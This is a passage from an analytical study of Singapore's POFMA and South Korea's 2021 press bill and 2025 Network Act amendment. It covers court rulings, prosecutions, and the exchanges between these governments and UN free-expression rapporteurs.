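In his last report to the Human Rights Council, in 2020, Kaye wrote of "growing concern" that Singapore would use POFMA "to address pandemic information". Singapore told the Council on 10 July that this concern was unfounded and implied that the government was suppressing genuine information or criticism (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020). In the same statement, it confirmed that it had used the Act to correct false statements about COVID-19. Kaye's prediction was therefore correct, and the disagreement was over whether such use was a problem. Singapore said that the false statements would have caused panic or confusion, or undermined trust in public institutions, and that people remained free to criticise its response to the virus.

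In that passage, Kaye mistakenly described POFMA as a law against "deliberate" falsehoods. The error favoured Singapore, because ministers can also issue correction directions to people who made honest mistakes.

Singapore later defended the Act by citing Article 19(3) of the ICCPR, which permits restrictions necessary to protect public health. Singapore had not joined the ICCPR at the time, nor had it by May 2026, when Amnesty International (2026) and other groups asked UN member states to press it to do so. Citing Article 19(3) did not bind Singapore to it, but a government that uses the clause to justify a law has little ground to object when the Rapporteur tests the law against the rest of the clause.

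POFMA does poorly on that test. Article 19(3) allows only restrictions that are necessary, whereas section 4 lets a minister act when it is "necessary or expedient". In the 2021 case, The Online Citizen asked the Court of Appeal to read the Act as requiring the least restrictive means available, which the UN Human Rights Committee treats as part of necessity. The court refused, saying that section 4 already contained an element of proportionality. Some orders might still pass, such as a correction attached to a false post about a COVID-19 death, which is a mild measure with an obvious link to public health. But the Act does not require the minister to check whether a milder measure would work.

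### Khan's claim about judicial oversight

Khan wrote in her 2021 report that some laws, "notably in Malaysia and Singapore", gave officials unfettered discretion "without judicial oversight". Singapore's Permanent Mission in Geneva replied on 2 July 2021 that she had failed to check basic facts (*Statement by the Permanent Mission of Singapore*, 2021). It pointed to the appeals provided for in sections 17, 29, 35 and 44 of the Act, and to judicial review. It also said Singapore had explained all this to Kaye two years earlier.

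Singapore was right, because by the time Khan's report came before the Council, the High Court had ruled on two challenges and the Court of Appeal had heard the appeals against both rulings. Other critics had made similar claims. The International Commission of Jurists' *Singapore* (2019) warned that the bill would make the government "the sole arbiter" of permissible information online. But Khan's mistake is harder to excuse because her office had Singapore's letter to Kaye on file. She could have written that judicial oversight comes too late, which would have been much harder for Singapore to rebut.

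The Singapore Democratic Party published a Facebook post with a graph showing a fall in "local PMET employment", meaning employment of professionals, managers, executives and technicians. The manpower minister ordered a correction because official figures showed such employment rising among citizens and permanent residents together. The High Court upheld the order in February 2020. On 8 October 2021 the Court of Appeal set aside that part of the order because readers would have taken "local" to mean citizens only, so the minister had corrected a claim the post did not make. By then the order had been in force for almost 22 months, including during the general election of July 2020.

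The case is also evidence against Khan's position, since a court did overrule a minister. The party lost its challenges to the other directions it received, which concerned a claim that more local professionals were losing their jobs.

Singapore justifies acting before a judge reviews the case by arguing that a false rumour can do its damage in the meantime. That is persuasive for a rumour that might start a riot or keep people from being vaccinated, but much less so for a six-month-old party article about employment. The minister in charge of a subject also decides whether criticism on that subject is false. The manpower minister ruled on claims about employment, and the home affairs minister ruled on claims about how Singapore's prisons carry out executions. An independent official or a duty judge could issue urgent orders nearly as fast, without that conflict of interest.

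### The burden of proof

According to Chan (2022), in *Online Falsehoods, Constitutional Free Speech and Its Limits*, the judgment was the Court of Appeal's first on whether correction directions are constitutional. The five judges were unanimous, according to Tan (2022), in *O Say Can You See…*. The government had argued that false speech has no constitutional protection, so a direction could not infringe the right to free speech. The judges rejected this argument for statements that no court had yet found false, because "the Minister may, after all, be mistaken". But they held that a correction direction does not restrict free speech, since the original statement stays up. They added that the Act would be constitutional even if directions did restrict speech, because falsehoods that undermine trust in the government can threaten public order.

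High Court judges had disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. In the party's case, Justice Ang Cheng Hock placed it on the minister, partly because ministers have far more information than the people they correct. In The Online Citizen's case, Justice Belinda Ang placed it on the recipient of the order. The Court of Appeal took a middle course. The recipient must first offer some material that might turn out to support an arguable case. If the recipient does so, the minister must produce evidence that the order was justified, and the court decides which side is more likely to be right.

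One reason the court gave was the ordinary presumption that officials act lawfully. The first step is also fairly easy when the facts are public. The party, for instance, could argue from published employment statistics. It is much harder when the state holds the evidence. The Online Citizen had reported a Malaysian group's claim, based on an anonymous former prison officer, that guards at Changi Prison kicked prisoners' necks if the rope broke during a hanging. A prison official denied it in a sworn statement. In the High Court the site took no position on whether the claim was true and argued that it had merely reported what the group said. On appeal it applied to submit two sworn statements from a Malaysian lawyer supporting the claim, but by the hearing its case no longer focused on proving the claim, and the court made no order on the application. The court dismissed the appeal, holding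 that POFMA covers false claims repeated in neutral news reports.

The court may well have been right about the facts, because it had admitted no evidence for the allegation. But the UN Human Rights Committee requires the government to justify a restriction from the start. Under the Singapore rule, a news site that reports a whistleblower's account must find some support for it before the government has to answer in court. The whistleblower may be unwilling to come forward.

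### Whether corrections silence anyone

Singapore told the Council in 2021 that correction directions "do not silence anyone" and that people could read both versions and decide for themselves. A correction direction does leave the original post up, which makes it much milder than the removal orders that police could issue under Malaysia's 2021 ordinance. But the Act also lets ministers order people to take statements down. *Falsehoods, Foreign Interference, and Compelled Speech in Singapore* (2023) likewise counts stop communication directions among the government's powers.

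A correction direction also forces people to publish something they may not believe. The Online Citizen argued that this was compelled speech, a doctrine from American constitutional law. The Court of Appeal answered that the site could have added an equally visible note saying it was challenging the order. That is reasonable for a publisher willing to run both notices, but the correction notices in these cases stated as fact that the post contained "a false statement of fact", rather than attributing that view to a minister. A notice attributed to the minister would inform readers just as well and be easier to defend as a right of reply.

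Singapore can block websites that refuse to publish a notice. In November 2025 it blocked the news site MalaysiaNow, which had declined to comply with orders over its coverage of the execution of Pannir Selvam Pranthaman, a Malaysian, according to The Online Citizen. The government can also name a website a "declared online location". Nobody may then profit from running it or place paid content on it for readers in Singapore, and the government can order internet providers to block it.

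Kokila Annamalai, a campaigner against the death penalty, refused an order to publish a correction to an October 2024 post about a prisoner facing execution. Prosecutors charged her on 23 April 2026 with defying the order. Links' *Joint statement* (2026) called this the second criminal prosecution under POFMA. Her supporters said the order would have made her declare her own views false. On 22 September FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, listed her among activists facing criminal proceedings.

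The first prosecution is more awkward for Singapore, because the defendant, Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, had published every correction. Rajoo, a government critic, complied with directions in 2023 over TikTok videos about voting secrecy, pensions and public housing. The authorities gave him a two-year conditional warning in 2024. They decided that he broke it in August 2025 with a video that they said falsely claimed the state would fund recruiting people from mainland China as future leaders. In March 2026 prosecutors brought three charges under section 7, two of defamation and one of attempting to promote racial ill will.

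Some of these charges may be defensible. A false claim that votes are not secret could frighten people out of voting, and stirring up racial hostility is a recognised harm. Claims about the affordability of public housing are closer to ordinary political argument. Foo correctly said in 2019 that a direction creates no criminal liability, but Rajoo's case shows that publishing the correction does not protect the speaker from prosecution over the same video. The risk of prosecution gives people a reason to stay quiet even if their posts remain online.

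CIVICUS Monitor (2026) says the government has used the Act "overwhelmingly" against human rights defenders and critics. The cases involving executions support this concern, although Singapore can cite its COVID-19 corrections as a use that protected the public.

### Later exchanges

Khan wrote to Singapore again on 8 December 2021, with two other UN experts, about a different law, the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act. Singapore replied on 17 February 2022, according to *Singapore's reply to a Joint Communication from Special Procedures Mandate Holders* (Permanent Mission of Singapore in Geneva, 2022).

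Other governments have since pressed Singapore over POFMA. In 2021, several states asked it to review or repeal the Act during its Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine each other's human rights records. States called for repeal again at the next review on 12 May 2026, where 142 countries made recommendations on a range of subjects, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore urged to end executions, repeal POFMA and establish human rights body* (2026). Singapore rejected most of the critical recommendations.

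## South Korea and other countries, 2020 to 2026

Malaysia and Singapore were part of a wider trend. Khan's 2021 report cited an International Press Institute count of at least 17 states that had passed laws within a year against "problematic" information about the pandemic. It also cited Committee to Protect Journalists figures showing that at least 34 journalists went to jail on "fake news" charges in 2020, compared with one in 2012. South Korea chose to punish false reports with heavy damages instead of prison, first in a 2021 bill that failed and then in a 2025 law that is now in force.

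### Khan's survey of national laws

Khan's main criticism was that many of these laws define neither the falsehood nor the harm precisely, and do not require a strong link between the two. She cited Qatar's penal code and a 2020 letter about it (QAT 1/2020) to illustrate overly broad definitions of harm, and a letter to Burkina Faso (OL BFA 2/2020) to illustrate excessive punishment.

Khan also gave examples of governments prosecuting people. Egypt charged human rights defenders and journalists with spreading "false news" after they published reports on human rights there. Khan cited five letters to Egypt from 2020 alone, two of them urgent appeals. Bangladesh detained cartoonists, bloggers and journalists under the Digital Security Act, and allegations of torture and death in custody followed. For Bangladesh, she cited an "other letter" from 2018 (OL BGD 4/2018) and an allegation letter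 from 2020 (AL BGD 7/2020).

Some courts had reached similar conclusions about older laws. Khan noted that judges in Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe had ruled false-news offences unconstitutional, including some from colonial times. A West African regional court ordered the Gambia to repeal its false-news, sedition and criminal defamation laws. (Khan dated that ruling to 2016, but the judgment number she cited suggests 2018.) These rulings strengthen her argument because governments cannot dismiss them as one UN expert's opinion.

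The survey is brief. It cites letters to governments but does not report their replies, which is how Khan came to repeat a claim about Singapore that its government had already rebutted. Khan also used Turkey to show how governments exploit vague false-news laws, but the Turkish provisions she quoted punish people who "denigrate the Turkish nation" or "insult the President". Those offences restrict speech severely, but they apply whether or not a statement is false.

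### South Korea's press bill of 2021

In 2021 President Moon Jae-in's Democratic Party proposed amending the Press Arbitration Act, which deals with harm caused by news reports. The bill would have let courts award up to five times the actual loss for a false or manipulated report. It defined this as reporting or passing on "false information or information manipulated to be misconstrued as facts", according to Daum's *UN special rapporteur warns media law is 'seriously detrimental'*. The bill's broad presumptions of intent or gross negligence would have required outlets to prove otherwise.

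There is a reasonable case for higher damages, because ordinary damages do not deter an outlet that earns more from a false story than it will have to pay the victim. But according to Human Rights Watch's *South Korea Withdraws Proposed Media Restrictions* (2021), the government also had its own grievance about poorly sourced negative coverage, which it called "fake news".

ARTICLE 19's *South Korea* reports that a parliamentary committee approved the bill on 19 August and the party planned a final vote for 30 August. On 22 August, Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, asked Khan through Kaye to intervene. Khan wrote to the government five days later, a response that Open Net Korea's *UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression Sends Official Communication to Government* (2021) called exceptionally swift.

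South Korea has joined the ICCPR, so Khan could rely on Article 19(3) directly. Jung's *UN criticizes Korean ruling party's push for 'fake news' bill* reports that Khan wrote that the bill failed on legality, necessity and proportionality. She repeated that banning false information is not a legitimate aim in itself, and said the bill seemed to lack a direct connection to any of the listed aims. The last point was the weakest part of her letter, because the bill offered damages to people harmed by a report, and Article 19(3) expressly lists the rights and reputations of others.

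Her more specific objections, which Open Net Korea summarised, were stronger:

- The bill covered "infringement of personality rights or mental distress", which she considered unclear. Almost any critical article distresses the person it criticises.
- It created a new category of false reporting alongside the existing law of defamation.
- To rebut the presumption of intent or gross negligence, a news outlet might have to reveal its sources. A reporter who relied on an official's leak, for instance, might have to name the official to show that the story had a proper basis.
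- Internet news services would also be liable for the reports they carried, which would give them "enormous power" to censor privately.

Khan also feared that reporters would censor themselves ahead of the presidential election in March 2022, just when they needed to be free to criticise powerful people.

### The reply and the bill's withdrawal

According to Daum, the government replied that South Korea had worked hard for freedom of expression and that the National Assembly was discussing a revision with the help of a consultative group. The reply, as reported, addressed none of her specific objections, but it was more promising than Singapore's because the bill was open to change.

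The consultative group's revised bill removed the presumption of intent and gross negligence but kept punitive damages, according to Open Net Korea's *UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression Holds Press Conference* (2021). Human Rights Watch (2021) welcomed the revisions but said the bill would still discourage critical reporting.

Khan held an online press conference on 24 September, three days before the rescheduled vote. She had heard informally that lawmakers might reduce the maximum damages from five times the loss to three, which she said would still be disproportionate. She wanted them to remove or carefully reconsider the punitive damages and the vague wording on untrue information, according to The Korea Times' *UN rapporteur voices concern 'fake news' bill would hurt Korea's reputation*. She said that "tinkering along the edges" would not be enough. She also appealed to South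 Korea's reputation, saying that other countries saw it as a model of media freedom.

She did not say what level of damages would be acceptable or why three times the loss was too much. Her objection would have been more useful to legislators if she had explained when, if ever, a court may award more than the victim lost.

On 29 September the Democratic Party agreed to shelve the bill, according to the International Federation of Journalists' *South Korea*. The party had a majority and could have passed it without the opposition.

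It is difficult to credit Khan's letter with much of this. Peyrègne (2021), in *Global Press stands with South Korean media*, reported that two world press bodies had called on 12 August for the bill's withdrawal, more than two weeks before she wrote. Foreign correspondents in Seoul had also objected by 24 August, and the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan supported them in its *Freedom of Press Statement on the Press Arbitration Act Amendment* (2021). Seven Korean media organisations were protesting too. According to Jung, the party postponed the vote of 30 August because of resistance from the opposition and civic groups. The government already had Khan's letter by then, but OHCHR did not publish it until 1 September, so it could not yet have added to the public pressure.

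The letter may have mattered more in September. The revised bill dropped the presumption that Khan had criticised, although rights groups had wanted the same change. On 23 September Moon said that the media, civic groups and "the international community", which included the press bodies as well as Khan, had raised issues that needed thorough review. Human Rights Watch linked the withdrawal to campaigning by a coalition that included itself, ARTICLE 19 and Open Net Korea. Khan probably strengthened a campaign that was already succeeding.

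### The Network Act amendment of 2025

The Democratic Party returned to the idea after Lee Jae Myung became president, this time by amending the Information and Communications Network Act, which covers online content in general. The Assembly passed the amendment on 24 December 2025 by 170 votes to 3, with four abstentions, after many opposition members boycotted the vote, according to DW's *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy* (2026). International IDEA's *Lawmakers approve controversial bill targeting fake news* (2025) notes that the cabinet approved its promulgation six days later.

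The government promulgated the law on 6 January 2026, and it took effect on 7 July, according to the law firm BKL's *Partial Amendment to the Enforcement Decree of the Network Act* (2026). Another law firm, Shin & Kim, gives the same starting date in its account of the regulator's announcement, so the 6 July date in a letter from the US House Judiciary Committee (2026) is a day early.

The law defines false or manipulated information as content that is wholly or partly untrue, or that someone has altered so that people mistake it for fact, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force* (2026). The first part of this definition resembles the "wholly or partly false" wording in Malaysia's 2018 Act, but South Korea's law sets further conditions for enhanced damages.

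A court can award up to five times the loss only against someone who publishes online as a business. The publisher must have posted at least three items in the previous three months, earned revenue from posting, and had either 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 monthly views. According to *It's Not Online Pre-Censorship* (Lee, 2026), the publisher must also have known that the information was illegal, false or fabricated, and intended to harm someone or make an unjust gain. When the loss is hard to calculate, the court can set it at up to 50 million won (about US$33,000).

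Suppose the owner of a video channel with 150,000 subscribers falsely says that a restaurant poisoned its customers, and the restaurant proves that it lost 20 million won. The court can award up to 100 million won if the owner invented the story to ruin a competitor, but the restaurant cannot claim enhanced damages if the owner honestly relied on a mistaken health inspector.

The regulator, the Korea Media and Communications Commission, can also fine commercial publishers up to 1 billion won (about US$656,000) if they distribute information at least twice after a court has ruled in a final judgment that it is illegal, false or manipulated. The fine applies to publishers with audiences of any size. This is the law's most defensible part on legality, since the publisher can read the judgment and know exactly what not to repeat, but the maximum fine is very high for a small channel.

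Information-sharing platforms with at least a million daily users must handle complaints about false content, adopt their own policies on it and publish a report at least every six months. They can ask outside fact-checkers to decide difficult cases. When they remove content, they must tell both sides why, and either side has six months to object. Platforms themselves do not face enhanced damages.

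### The government's case and its critics

Ryu Shin-hwan, a member of the regulator, said the law targets "malicious content creators" who profit from falsehoods. He said platforms and fact-checkers, not the government, would judge what is false. News reports in the public interest are exempt from enhanced damages if the outlet had reasonable grounds to believe them. Courts can dismiss lawsuits that aim to obstruct legitimate criticism, and must publicise the dismissal when a public figure brought the case. Public figures under the law include election candidates, senior officials, party leaders and the heads of large companies.

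These safeguards are substantial, and neither Malaysia's Act nor POFMA protects honest mistakes as well. But an outlet may still have to go through a lawsuit to benefit from them. Intent to make an unjust gain could also be a weak limit, since every publisher the law covers earns money from its posts. Much will depend on whether courts treat ordinary advertising revenue as evidence of that intent.

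Leaving decisions to platforms avoids the problem in Singapore, where ministers rule on criticism of their own departments. It also lets a company remove a post before any court has considered it. Ryu acknowledged that South Korea does not yet have enough fact-checkers. The government supports fact-checking bodies through a "transparency center" but says it does not interfere in their work.

Kim's *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect* (2026) reported that journalists feared the law would discourage criticism of officials, politicians and large businesses. IPI, the press-freedom group whose count of pandemic laws Khan had used, asked the government to delay the law and assess its risks to human rights. The Asia Business Daily's *Amended ICT Network Act Infringes on Freedom of Expression* found that concerns about the burden of punitive damages had come up in the Assembly's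 own deliberations.

American critics overstated their case, as Kaye and Khan sometimes had. In its letter of 6 August 2026, the House Judiciary Committee said the regulator could fine people whom it "deems" to have spread false information, but the regulator can do so only after a court has given a final judgment. The committee also said that the "vast majority" of the platforms covered were American. Before the government narrowed the rules, its impact analysis had expected them to cover 15 companies, nine foreign and six Korean. South Korea's foreign ministry rejected the criticism the next day and said the law would strengthen protection for users, according to *Korea denies 'fake news' law discriminates against US tech firms* (Bahk, 2026).

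### No letter before the vote

Khan did not write to South Korea before the Assembly passed the 2025 law. In January 2026 her office said that she was following the matter "very closely" but that "it was not possible to take action before, due to numerous other commitments", according to The Korea Times' *UN envoy signals scrutiny over 'fake news' law*. This explanation is plausible, since few staff support each UN expert. But the Democratic Party had announced its plan in September 2025, and in 2021 Khan took only five days to respond to Open Net Korea's request. When her office commented, President Lee had already approved the law, so a letter could no longer influence the vote.

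News reports on the law up to October 2026 mention no letter to Seoul from Khan or her successor, Maldonado. OHCHR published the 2021 letter five days after Khan sent it, so a letter about the new law would probably have become public quickly too. The Korea Times (2026) reported in January that UNESCO, a separate UN agency, had expressed concern.

Khan's objections to the 2021 bill are therefore the best guide to what she might have written.

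| | Press Arbitration bill, 2021 | Network Act amendment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | News media | News outlets and other commercial publishers online with large audiences |
| What counts as false | False information, or information manipulated to pass as fact | Wholly or partly untrue content, or content altered to pass as fact |
| State of mind for enhanced damages | Intent or gross negligence, which the first version broadly presumed | Knowledge of illegality or falsity, and intent to harm or make an unjust gain |
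| Maximum damages | Five times the loss; lawmakers discussed three | Five times the loss |
| Online intermediaries | Internet news services liable for reports they carried | Large platforms must handle complaints but do not face enhanced damages |
| Outcome | Shelved in September 2021 | In force since 7 July 2026 |

The 2025 law partly meets her objections to the presumption of intent and the liability of intermediaries. It does not meet her objection to the damages, since she considered even three times the loss disproportionate. It also applies well beyond the press, which resolves the complaint that the 2021 bill singled out journalists, but it exposes many more people to lawsuits.

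### The first months

The Korea Internet Self-governance Organization (KISO), an industry body that reviews content for its member platforms, decided its first 23 cases under the law by early September. It found that none involved false or manipulated information in the legal sense (변, 2026, *허위·조작 KISO 첫 심의 23건 모두 '해당없음'*). KISO said that, besides falsity, the law requires that the person posting had the necessary purpose or intent and that the post infringed specific rights or the public interest. This reading is much narrower than the definition alone suggests, although "the public interest" is broader than the aims in Article 19(3).

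KISO said the predicted chilling effect had not appeared in its cases. Those cases are weak evidence against a chilling effect, because they cannot show what people decided not to publish.

By 1 October KISO had found three items that did meet the test, and it asked its members to delete or block them. One was an AI-generated fake newspaper that distorted the history of the May 1980 Gwangju pro-democracy uprising (변, 2026, *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다*). A forged newspaper is easier to restrict than the mistaken views of history that the UN Human Rights Committee protects, because it fabricates a source instead of offering an opinion. The next cases may be harder if they involve a sincere but mistaken account of the uprising.

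The National Assembly's research service was more worried than KISO. In September it warned that the combination of criminal penalties, punitive damages, fines and action by platforms could increase self-censorship, according to 서 (2026), in *입법조사처 "7·7 정통망법, 표현의 자유 위축 우려"*. It also found too few safeguards against platforms removing too much. It proposed a separate online safety law under which platforms would assess the risks of their services and limit how far they recommend harmful content or let people profit from it. Such limits could slow the spread of a falsehood and would be less restrictive than deletion, since the post would stay available.
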